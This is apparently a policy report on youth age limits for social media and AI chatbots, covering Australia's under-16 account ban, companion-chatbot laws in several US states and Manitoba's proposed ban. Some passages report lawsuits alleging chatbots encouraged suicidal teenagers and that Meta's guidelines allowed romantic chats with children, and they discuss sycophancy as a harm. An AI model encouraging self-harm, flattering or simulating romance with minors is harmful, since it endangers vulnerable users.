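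The survey could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, or a serious harm, among the children who lost their accounts, so these findings don't show that leaving social media has no effect. The smallest change that the researchers reported as statistically significant was 0.09 standard deviations, averaged over all the children. Only 13% of the children had gone from having an account to having none. If only they benefited, their wellbeing would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations to move the average that far. That is a larger improvement than the Danish families saw when they gave up nearly all leisure screen time.

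#### Has the pressure to join eased?

Some early results bear on Rachel Bendayan's argument that teenagers feel they have no choice but to be on social media. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%.

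These changes are modest, and publicity rather than account closures may have caused them. But an age limit is supposed to help by changing what the whole group does, so it is encouraging that beliefs about the group changed first. The risk is that enforcement stays patchy. One teenager told the researchers that "just because I follow the rules I miss out", and a child in that position loses social media without the benefit of having friends leave too.

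### What one year can and cannot show

The law has been in force for a year, but eSafety's published evaluation only runs to April 2026. eSafety collected more data in June and July, planned another round for November and December, and will survey families again at the end of 2027. It is also collecting data on actual use from the children's phones, which should be more reliable than their memories, according to its technical report (eSafety, 2026). The platforms have urged caution about the early data, as iTnews reports in *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. That caution is reasonable, and it applies equally to claims that the lack of change in wellbeing proves the law has failed.

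The bigger difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. The law began throughout Australia on the same day, so nobody can compare children under it with similar Australian children who are not. The evaluation instead compares the same children before and after. They were a few months older the second time, and children tend to use more social media as they get older, so account ownership would probably have risen without the law. If so, the law's true effect was somewhat larger than 10 points.

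The Newcastle study allows a rough comparison because it includes people over 16. Daily use rose in that group, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds. This pattern is consistent with a small effect of the law. But with 408 participants spread over three age groups, it could also be due to chance, and older teenagers differ from younger ones in many other ways.

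eSafety also plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison needs care, because the children who kept accounts may be more determined to stay online or have less strict parents. Comparing children just under 16 with those just over would be fairer. eSafety's original sample of 4,121 included 16-year-olds, although its first report leaves them out.

The law may also have its greatest effect, good or bad, on children who were too young for social media when it began. Closing a 15-year-old's account interrupts friendships and habits she already has. A 10-year-old today might not open an account until 2032, so no survey can yet measure the law's effect on children that age. There is also no evidence on trans and gender-diverse young people, who are among those with most to lose. Only 11 of the 803 children were in this group, too few to analyse separately.

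Another reason for caution about eSafety's interpretation of its results is that it enforces the law and is preparing cases against the same platforms that its report blames for the law's limited effect. Stanford's involvement, outside peer review and a publicly registered method, linked from eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* page, all reduce the risk of bias. The children's answers also support the criticism of the platforms. Still, Canadian MPs should give more weight to the figures than to eSafety's interpretation of them.

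Most of the later Australian results will probably appear too late for the Canadian committee to use when it considers amendments. Canada could learn more from its own rule by surveying children before the rule takes effect, including 16- and 17-year-olds as a comparison group.

### The High Court challenges

All seven judges of Australia's highest court heard two challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November 2026. No ruling had been reported as of 6 December.

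The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, brought one case, and Reddit brought the other. Both rely on the freedom of political communication. The court has long held that Australia's constitution implies this freedom because voters need to discuss politics to choose a government. The freedom limits the laws Parliament can make and is narrower than a general right to free expression. A law that burdens political communication can still be valid if it serves a legitimate purpose and the burden is proportionate to that purpose.

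Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reported. Under-16s cannot vote yet, but they soon will, and they can already hold political opinions and influence adults. The government's lawyer answered that the curb on political expression was modest, non-partisan and justified. Children can still read much of what platforms publish, which supports the government's argument, but that access is less useful to a 15-year-old who wants to reply or post.

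Either side could cite the compliance figures in court. If most children still have accounts, the law has so far restricted very little speech but also protected few children. A court would probably focus more on what the law could do once companies obey it.

Reddit also argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). If it won on that point alone, the law would still apply to the others, but a win on the political communication argument could overturn the whole age limit.

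Two 15-year-olds, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland, were originally plaintiffs in the Digital Freedom Project's case, but withdrew over concerns that they could be liable for legal costs. Jones has since turned 16 and can have accounts again. His mother told reporters that she fears what social media can do to young people but thinks the ban will leave them ignorant of those dangers.

### How the law compares with C-34

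| | Australia | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Which services must keep under-16s out | Those that meet a legal definition; companies assess themselves | Those that Cabinet names |
| What they must do | Take reasonable steps | Use adequate age checks designed to keep under-16s from having accounts |
| Exemption for safe design | None to apply for, but a platform without certain features falls outside the definition | The Commission may exempt a service with adequate safeguards |
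| Duties on platform design | None in the age law | Design features for children, measures against harmful content and a digital safety plan |
| Regulator in place at the start | Yes | Not unless Cabinet delays the rule |
| AI chatbots | Outside the age law; separate codes apply | Safety duties, but no general minimum age |
| Alternative to government ID | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | A$109.2 million, imposed by a court | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, imposed by the Commission |

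C-34 is clearer about which services the age limit covers. A company would know whether it was on Cabinet's list, whereas Reddit has had to ask a court whether the Australian definition covers it. But the Australian definition can cover a new app without ministers having to act, while under C-34, Cabinet would need to watch for newly popular apps and add them to its list.

The Canadian bill also has better tools for enforcement. The Commission could gather evidence from its first day, while eSafety received comparable powers only after months of investigation. The Commission could also impose a penalty without going to court. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the Canadian maximum of $3 billion for one violation is more than 25 times the Australian maximum.

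eSafety had ten years of experience when the law began. It had published formal guidance almost three months earlier, and platforms had known for a year that the law was coming. Even so, eSafety could not bring a case within ten months. A Canadian regulator that has to hire its first inspector would probably take longer, even with stronger powers. This is another good reason to set up the Commission before starting the account rule.

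Canada should also copy the Australian protection for people who can't or won't show ID. A short amendment would be enough.

#### What the exemption could avoid

Matheson is partly right that C-34 is not an Australian-style ban. The exemption could help Canada avoid some of the problems Australia has had with its law, if the Commission grants it to platforms that teenagers use.

The clearest gain from exempting a platform would be that children could be honest about their age. An Australian 14-year-old who stays on a platform with an account that lists her as 16 may lose the settings meant for someone her age, and may be reluctant to tell her parents if a stranger threatens her. On an exempt Canadian platform, she could keep an account under her real age, with whatever safeguards the Commission required, and her parents would have no reason to think she had left. She could also stay in touch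 with her friends there, and would have less reason to move to a smaller app with fewer moderators.

C-34's exemption would also reward better design, as Australia's law now does to some extent. Since March, a company there can avoid the age limit by dropping personalized recommendations and the listed logged-in features. That test is far more specific than C-34's "adequate safeguards", so a company can work out for itself what it has to do. The test is also cruder. It covers the whole platform, so turning off the endless feed only for teenagers may not be enough, and a platform could drop every listed feature and still do little about bullying or sexual extortion. The Commission could use the Australian list as a minimum and add requirements on how platforms handle contact from strangers and reports of abuse.

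#### What Canada would share

Canadian platforms would rely on the same imperfect age checks as Australian ones. The Commission would also face a problem similar to eSafety's, because it would have to prove that a company's measures were inadequate. And children could keep watching without accounts, as most of the Australian children who lost theirs have done.

The most serious shared problem is that weak enforcement would undermine the exemption. A company will redesign its product to win back teenagers only if it has lost them. The evaluation's figures for individual platforms suggest that most had lost few teenagers by March and April.

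| Platform | Children with an account, before | After | Children using it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |

In the survey, TikTok lost 23% of its young account holders but only about 3% of its young users, a drop that could be due to chance. If a Canadian ban worked no better, TikTok would have little reason to seek an exemption by removing the features that keep teenagers watching. It could keep most of its teenage users by doing the minimum on age checks and waiting for the regulator to build a case.

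The Commission would therefore need to put at least as much effort into enforcing the ban on platforms that don't apply for an exemption as into examining those that do. It could start by surveying children twice a year about the accounts they hold on each named platform and publishing the results. It would make sense to begin inspections with companies that still had most of their under-16 users after six months.

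## Where minors are already barred from companion chatbots

No country appears to have barred everyone under 16 from all AI chatbots, the ban Liberal members voted for. The closest case is Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, which voluntarily stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters in November 2025. Most of the chatbot laws passed by American states and Australia restrict what a chatbot can do with minors but still let them use it.

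### The deaths and lawsuits before Character.AI's decision

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after confiding for months in a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. According to court documents cited by the ABA Journal, he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. His mother sued Character.AI that October.

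Two Texas families followed in December 2024 with a complaint that also named the company's founders and Google (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The parents of Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, sued in September 2025. She was 13 when she started using chatbots and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

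Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The lawsuits are good evidence of what some chatbots said to children in crisis, but they can't show how often this happens or whether the children would have lived without those conversations.

### What under-18s lost and what they kept

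Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, after announcing the change on 29 October. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit over the following weeks. The company said it was responding to questions from regulators and to news reports about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). It was accepting that filtering out sexual or violent replies might not be enough, although most chatbot laws rely heavily on filtering.

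Minors can still use the app, although SiliconANGLE described the change as barring them from it. The company told Fortune (2025) that it would give them ways to create videos, stories and streams with its characters. Its Stories feature, for example, lets a user choose how a plot develops instead of talking freely with a character, which makes it harder to confide in the character about daily life.

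Character.AI first uses account data to identify minors. Someone wrongly flagged as a minor can take a selfie or, if that fails, show ID to an outside company, Persona. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reported that users in Canada and several other countries had seen no checks by late November. These were only comments in an online thread, but they suggest that the restriction at first reached few Canadian teenagers who had lied about their age. A Welsh government guide on Hwb warned parents that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it.

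American state attorneys general made a similar criticism in an October 2026 court filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they said the restriction applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't cover Stories. They also cited company records showing that, by March 2025, 2.1 million of its 21.6 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. That is about 10%, but the true share is probably higher, because children who wanted fewer restrictions had a reason to claim to be adults.

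### Did the teenagers stop or go elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have published data on what these users did next, the most important question for Canada. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to ChatGPT or to a smaller companion app with fewer safeguards. Character.AI's change was the best chance so far to test Geist's prediction that a ban would push teenagers towards worse products.

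Character.AI could not have answered the question alone, since it cannot see what people do on other apps. Researchers would have had to survey the same teenagers before and after November 2025, as eSafety did for Australia's social media law, but they had less than a month between the announcement and the deadline to set that up. If Canada ever bars under-16s from companion apps, the government should pay for the first survey before it announces a start date.

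### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it restricted teenagers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed legal costs and said the business was unsustainable even without them. This account does not support the conclusion that a companion app can't survive without teenagers.

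The bankruptcy shows how easily a voluntary restriction could be lifted. The attorneys general warned that Character.AI's limit on minors "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They asked that any buyer keep restricting minors' open-ended chats and use age checks that don't rely only on a stated birth date.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder on 2 December, with an offer worth more than $32 million. Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to the company's safety standards. But the buyer is an investment vehicle formed in November, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, so it has no record to judge. A Delaware court will decide on 7 and 8 December whether the sale can go ahead.

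Barring minors from a chatbot does not delete their old conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale and that the buyer's initial $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has ordered an independent expert to review how any sale would affect users' privacy. A child who confided in a character at 13 and was barred from the app at 14 could find that a company she has never heard of owns the transcript. A Canadian age limit should therefore come with a duty to let young users export their chats and then erase them.

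### California's veto and its two laws

California lawmakers came close to barring minors from many companion chatbots in 2025. Their bill, AB 1064, would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations.

According to a presentation by WaTech (2025), Washington state's technology agency, the bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting relationship in three ways. It had to remember earlier conversations to personalize later ones, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, which Google and other companies fund, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool that didn't fit this definition, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over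 California's AI Companion Bills*. He was exaggerating, because a chatbot had to do all three, and a mathematics tutor doesn't need to ask how a student is feeling. But a general assistant with a memory and a friendly manner could easily qualify.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He supported its goal but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might end up banning minors from conversational AI altogether. That worry was well founded, because no company can prove that a chatbot will never say something harmful, and a cautious one would have shut out every minor. Newsom also argued that young people need to learn to use AI safely. Miller gave a similar reason for leaving a minimum age out of C-34, pointing to chatbots' role in education.

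Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, in the same month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and tell users they are talking to AI. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator.

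The duties to minors had a weakness, because they applied only when the operator *knew* the user's age. Several other states drafted similar wording in 2026. In Hawaii, for example, the duties would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that some safety advocates think this lets companies avoid the rules when they suspect a user is a child but have not been told.

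California has since closed that gap. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A birth date that the user types in won't be enough. For apps, the phone's operating system will usually pass on the user's age bracket. On the web, companies may need face scans, ID or a cryptographic method that confirms only whether someone is a minor.

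Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess risks before releasing a new model, undergo independent audits and turn off long-term memory by default. If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide, the company will have to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

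A company can avoid nearly all of this by checking ages, publishing how it does so, and keeping minors out. Adam's Law sets no minimum age, but it makes excluding teenagers cheaper for any company that earns little from them. C-34's chatbot duties could have the same effect, since a small operator might rather block Canadians under 18 than design features for them. If enough useful services did this, Canadian teenagers would face something close to the ban that Miller rejected.

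### New York's list of banned features

New York's law is closer to a ban on companionship for minors, though it doesn't ban the chatbots themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators must not offer twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to anyone under 18 or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

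The features include sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, simulated emotional relationships, and "flattery or sycophancy", according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) adds that a chatbot may not pretend to be a minor's friend.

New York's law is likely to cover general assistants. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative system with "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition exempts customer service and research tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, which ChatGPT can. This test is sensible because a company can't avoid the rules by calling its product a study aid.

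New York's law means more age checks for adults. Popular AI points out that an operator must either remove the listed features for everyone in the state or verify that the people who want them are adults. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to offer several ways to prove age, including one without government ID, and delete the data afterwards. C-34 also has a deletion rule for its age checks but does not require an alternative to ID.

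Sycophancy will be the hardest feature to police. Telling a discouraged 14-year-old that her essay has a strong opening might be flattery or good teaching. Companies that fear penalties may make their chatbots less warm than necessary. Even so, New York has addressed sycophancy, a harm missing from C-34's list of harmful behaviours.

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. Eichen and Leong report that it requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public. As far as their account and the text of New York's law show, the Colorado, California and New York laws set no minimum age for chatbots.

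### The bill in Congress

The GUARD Act would go further by barring everyone under 18 in the United States from AI companions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, announced it in October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its restriction. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The bill would also criminalize some conduct, such as a company's chatbot having sexually explicit conversations with minors.

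The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, and there has been no report since of it becoming law. It also competes with other proposals. According to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed "family accounts" that would let parents control how their children use chatbots. In August another Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, some of them about chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, these bills would conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

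IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Hawley insists his bill does not ban chatbots altogether and that companies can still offer children age-appropriate products. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that in practice the bill would keep children off chatbots entirely. ITIF describes the bill's "companions" as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Most general assistants do some of these things. Civil liberties groups also think the wording is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

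ChatGPT might fall outside the ban if courts looked at what the company set out to build. If they looked at how it responds to a lonely teenager, the ban would probably cover it, and OpenAI would have to make a plainer version for minors or turn them away. McQue reports that companies have been lobbying states for wording that exempts some of their key products, so much of the argument over any companion ban is likely to be about how it defines a companion.

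ITIF opposes blanket bans more generally. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and complained that many copy social media rules that don't work, including age verification. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls are worth having, but they help least when parents don't know their child uses a chatbot.

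### Why Australia's codes restrict content

Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companies to check a user's age before their companion chatbots provide sexual material or material encouraging self-harm. Companies drafted the codes, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, made them enforceable by registering them. The codes are separate from Australia's ban on social media accounts, which doesn't cover chatbots.

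A 15-year-old in Sydney can therefore talk to a companion chatbot every night without breaking any rule. The chatbot can remember past conversations, say it missed her and become the first place she turns after a bad day. The codes only require the operator to keep certain subjects out of the conversations. An operator that blocked those subjects for all users would probably have little need to check ages.

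This approach takes very little away from teenagers and targets some of the worst conversations alleged in the American lawsuits. But it does not address dependence, because a chatbot can be hard to stop using even if it never mentions sex or suicide. In October 2025 eSafety ordered four companion companies, including Character.AI's owner, to explain how they were protecting children. In its public guide to Character.AI, eSafety also tells parents about limits that the company set for itself, as the Welsh guide does. eSafety notes that under-18s can no longer have open-ended chats, a restriction the codes did not require.

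### Rules in other countries

Since October 2025, children under 14 in Italy have needed a parent's consent to use any AI technology. The rule is nearly as broad as the Liberal resolution in Canada, which would also have covered 14- and 15-year-olds and had no exception for parental consent.

In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to the chatbot's handling of personal data and lack of age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians began making more use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, and other tools for getting around blocks. The block applied to adults as well as minors. A teenager in Canada could also use a VPN to get around a ban that applied only there, unless the company had tied her age to her account.

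In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with parental consent allowed from 13. The request closely resembles the Liberal resolution and, like it, was not binding. The next month, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a guardian's consent before a human-like chatbot could offer a minor emotional companionship.

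### The age limits companies set themselves

The largest AI companies disagree about how old their users should be, even though their products are similar.

| Company | Minimum age | What minors get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with a parent's consent under 18 | ChatGPT with limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play |
| Google | Usually 13, but younger children can use Gemini through an account a parent manages | Gemini with extra filters |
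| Meta | 13 | The Meta AI assistant; in January 2026 Meta announced a pause on AI characters for teenagers |
| Anthropic | 18 | No access to Claude's consumer app |

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18, using signals such as the account's age, when the person uses it and their stated age. Users it estimates to be under 18 get the teenage version. An adult wrongly placed in that version can correct the mistake through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie or an ID document, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

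The method spares most people from proving their age, but the signals are ambiguous. Someone who asks about algebra every weekday at four o'clock could be a student, a parent or a teacher. A mistake does much less harm than it would under a ban, because an adult wrongly treated as a minor can keep using the chatbot while she corrects the error.

Google also estimates users' ages from what they search for and watch. Anthropic flags users who say in conversation that they are under 18 and closes their accounts after a review. Eichen and Leong note that California's proposed standard rejects age limits that exist only in a company's terms. If Adam's Law covers Claude, Anthropic will have to do more than act when users say they are under 18.

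Meta's pause is the most useful example for Canada. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed that passage. Meta later decided to block teenagers from its characters until it had a new version with parental controls, but let them keep using the general assistant. So at least one large company considered it practical to separate the two. The weakness of this approach is that the assistant can be friendly too, and a teenager who misses her favourite character may ask the assistant to play that character.

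### Homework at four, company at midnight

Adam Raine's parents say in their lawsuit against OpenAI over his death that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and only later began to confide in it. OpenAI denies responsibility. A 15-year-old girl might likewise use one general assistant for chemistry in the afternoon and talk to it about being lonely at night. The rules differ widely in how they would treat her.

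| Where the line falls | Example | Her chemistry help | Her conversations at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | Liberal resolution 24360, not adopted in C-34 | Lost | Lost |
| Companion chatbots | GUARD Act, not passed | Probably kept, perhaps in a plainer version | Depends on how courts read "companion" |
| Safeguards on any chatbot that can act as a companion | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Kept, unless the company excludes minors | Kept, with memory off by default |
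| Certain features | New York, from January 2027 | Kept | Kept, without simulated friendship or flattery |
| Certain content | Australia's codes, in force | Kept | Kept, without sexual or self-harm material |

Of these rules, only a ban on all chatbots would certainly end the conversations at night, but it would also end the help with chemistry. A ban on companion chatbots would work well for an app that offers only a simulated boyfriend. It would either have no effect on her assistant or force the company to redesign it, depending on a few words in the definition.

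New York's approach best fits a girl who tells a chatbot she is lonely. The chatbot could still answer kindly and suggest people to talk to, but it could not claim to be her friend. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that she might lose little, since 11- to 15-year-olds found a plainer chatbot about as helpful as a friend-like one. She might still find the plainer version dull and look for a warmer app, so the same rules would have to cover small companion apps as well.

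Canada could adopt much of this without setting a minimum age, because the Commission could probably use section 21 to ban simulated friendship or romance with under-16s. It could go further for apps that offer little besides companionship. New York's law takes effect as the heritage committee starts to consider amendments, so MPs can ask OpenAI and Google what they have changed for minors there and why they couldn't do the same in Canada.

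## Manitoba's plan to bar children from both

Manitoba has promised an age limit for AI chatbots, a measure that federal ministers dropped. Premier Wab Kinew announced on 25 April 2026, two weeks after the federal Liberals' vote, that his province would be the first in Canada to bar children from both social media and chatbots. As of early December, his government does not appear to have tabled a bill.

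### What Kinew has promised

Kinew announced the plan to about 900 people at a New Democratic Party fundraiser in Winnipeg, according to Narcity's *Manitoba to ban social media for kids*. He said companies were using social media and chatbots to "hack our children's attention spans", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Canadian Province Says It Will Ban Social Media, AI For Youth* (2026). He also blamed social media for anxiety, depression, trafficking and suicide. Q107's *Manitoba set to become 1st province to ban social media for children* reported that he gave no age limit or start date.

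Three days later, Kinew said the ban would cover ChatGPT and YouTube, and CTV News gave the age as 16 and under. By 13 May the age was under 16, according to the Regina radio station CJME. The difference affects very roughly 18,000 Manitobans aged 16, who could keep their accounts under C-34.

Kinew argued for including chatbots on the grounds that "there really is no difference between AI and social media" in the underlying technology, because platforms use AI to keep people hooked. AI does run the feeds, but a feed selects from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot writes a private reply. The case for moving a whole group of friends off a platform at once hardly applies to a chatbot used for something like learning fractions.

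He also told reporters that social media was behind Donald Trump's presidency and Manitoba's measles outbreaks. These reasons concern adults, since children under 16 don't vote and their parents usually decide whether to vaccinate them.

A commissioner or regulator would first try to persuade companies to comply, and would impose steep fines if that failed. Kinew wants companies to face fines with "numbers with b's in them", meaning billions, and wants no penalties for children or parents. C-34's maximum penalties for the largest companies also run into the billions, and Quebec's privacy law already ties its maximum fines to global revenue, which makes fines of that size more plausible. Collecting such a fine would be harder if the company had no assets in Manitoba.

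Under a provincial ban, unlike a national one, a child could also avoid the rules by claiming to live in neighbouring Saskatchewan. The city of Flin Flon straddles the border, so two neighbours of the same age could fall under different rules. Kinew's government had not worked out how to stop children from using VPNs or someone else's details.

CJME reported that police had recently arrested an Ohio man on charges of luring a 10-year-old Manitoba girl into sending explicit images. She had used an older relative's phone to set up a Snapchat account. A face scan might have stopped her, but a check based on the phone owner's history might not have. Kinew suggested that a ban could at least make adults more alert to what social media does to children.

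In May, Kinew expected drafting to take time and said the measures might not be in place until 2027. Obby Khan, leader of the opposition Progressive Conservatives, accused him of trying to "steal the limelight" without a firm plan. The throne speech on 17 November was the government's last before the 2027 election. *NDP pledge middle-class tax cut* (Kitching, 2026) led with pledges that included a tax cut and a ban on AI in real estate photos, but not the children's ban. Kinew may still intend to introduce a bill, but he has less than about a year to pass it before the election.

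### Why the ban would start in schools

Education Minister Tracy Schmidt said Manitobans could expect the ban's first phase in schools, according to CP24's *Manitoba education minister says social media ban could start in schools* (2026). She compared it to the province's 2024 ban on cellphones in classrooms. Manitoba runs the school system, so it can do this without a dispute with Meta.

CBC News' *Manitoba's social media ban could bar teachers using YouTube in the classroom* (2026) reported that Kinew thought the ban would probably stop teachers from using YouTube in class. Some school divisions have built their own AI systems and want the province to consult them. CJME reported in April that Kinew warned schools might also have to stop using systems that run on technology from companies like OpenAI.

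The ban would start in schools, where children's use is best supervised. A teacher can choose a video, or a tutoring chatbot that gives hints instead of answers, as in the Turkish trial. A 13-year-old could lose the video and the tutoring chatbot at school and still have TikTok and a companion app at home. Manitoba should exempt tools that a teacher has chosen and supervises.

Keeping students off their own accounts during lessons is easier to defend. Mohammed Estaiteyeh, an education researcher at Brock University in Ontario, thinks the evidence is strong enough to restrict social media in classrooms. He is less sure about Ontario's idea of extending its 2024 classroom phone limits to all school property. In Brock University's *Brock experts call for more tech education* (2026), he asks what the extension would change and whether the province has evaluated the existing limits. He also points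 out that a phone ban affects schools differently depending on whether they have other devices for lessons.

A 2025 study in England supports his caution. Victoria Goodyear of the University of Birmingham and colleagues compared 1,227 students at 30 schools with strict or permissive phone rules. They found no significant difference in mental wellbeing or in total time on phones and social media. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so the schools may have differed in other ways. Still, the findings give Manitoba little reason to expect a school-day rule to change students' phone use much in the evening.

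### What the constitution lets a province do

The Constitution Act, 1867, which divides lawmaking powers between Ottawa and the provinces, does not mention the Internet, but several of the powers it lists could apply to a youth ban.

| Subject | Mainly whose power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Provinces | Rules on phones, apps and AI in schools; lessons about life online |
| Contracts, consumer protection and business practices | Provinces | Rules on how companies deal with young customers |
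| Hospitals and most health services | Provinces | Counselling and treatment |
| Telecommunications and broadcasting | Federal | Control over networks and perhaps some platforms |
| Criminal law | Federal | Offences such as luring a child |

Courts look at a law's main purpose and effect to decide which power it falls under, so Manitoba's chances of surviving a challenge would depend heavily on how it drafts the law. An order for Internet providers to block TikTok would probably fail. Quebec passed a law in 2016 requiring providers to block unlicensed gambling sites, and the province's Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that the law intruded on federal power over telecommunications.

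Kinew has suggested a more promising route through consumer protection, under which companies might have to include protections for children in their terms of service. He also said that a platform seems to be engaging in an "unfair business practice" if it knows its users are young and tailors its algorithm to them.

The best precedent for Manitoba's plan is Quebec's ban on most advertising aimed at children under 13. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had the power to pass the ban, even though it affected television, which Ottawa regulates. But Quebec's law applied to advertisers, and Manitoba's would apply to the platforms. If a court treated Instagram as a federal communications business, like a broadcaster, a provincial rule about who may hold an account could interfere too much with its core operations. A chatbot looks less like a broadcaster, so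 Manitoba may have a stronger claim to regulate ChatGPT than Instagram.

Reporters also asked how a province could have jurisdiction over foreign companies. Jurisdiction is probably a smaller obstacle. In December 2024, B.C.'s Supreme Court upheld an order by the provincial privacy commissioner against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, because its business had a sufficient connection to the province.

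#### If C-34 passes too

A federal law prevails over a provincial one when they conflict. If the Commission exempted Instagram from the account rule but Manitoba still barred under-16s from it, Meta could obey both laws by turning young Manitobans away. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld Saskatchewan's ban on tobacco displays in shops open to children, partly because shopkeepers could comply with both the ban and the federal law, which allowed such displays.

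Meta could also argue that Manitoba's social media ban defeats the purpose of the exemption, which is to let children use services that have become safe for them. Courts can set aside a provincial law for that reason too. Manitoba's chatbot ban would be less vulnerable because C-34 has no chatbot exemption for it to undercut. However, OpenAI could rely on one of the federal Act's stated purposes, which is to let people benefit from chatbots.

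Legal scholars seem to have published little on whether a province has the power to impose such a ban. Geist (2026) responded to the growing push for bans, including Kinew's, by arguing in *The Illusion of Protection* that they won't work, an objection that applies equally to a federal law. Judging by the precedents, rules about contracts and unfair practices would probably survive a challenge over provincial powers, but an outright ban on accounts would be more vulnerable. A Charter challenge would be a separate matter.

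### Where the other provinces stand

Kinew predicted in April that other provinces would join him. Several were interested, but most wanted Ottawa to act first.

| Province | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quebec | In 2025 an all-party legislative committee recommended requiring parental consent for social media accounts under 14 |
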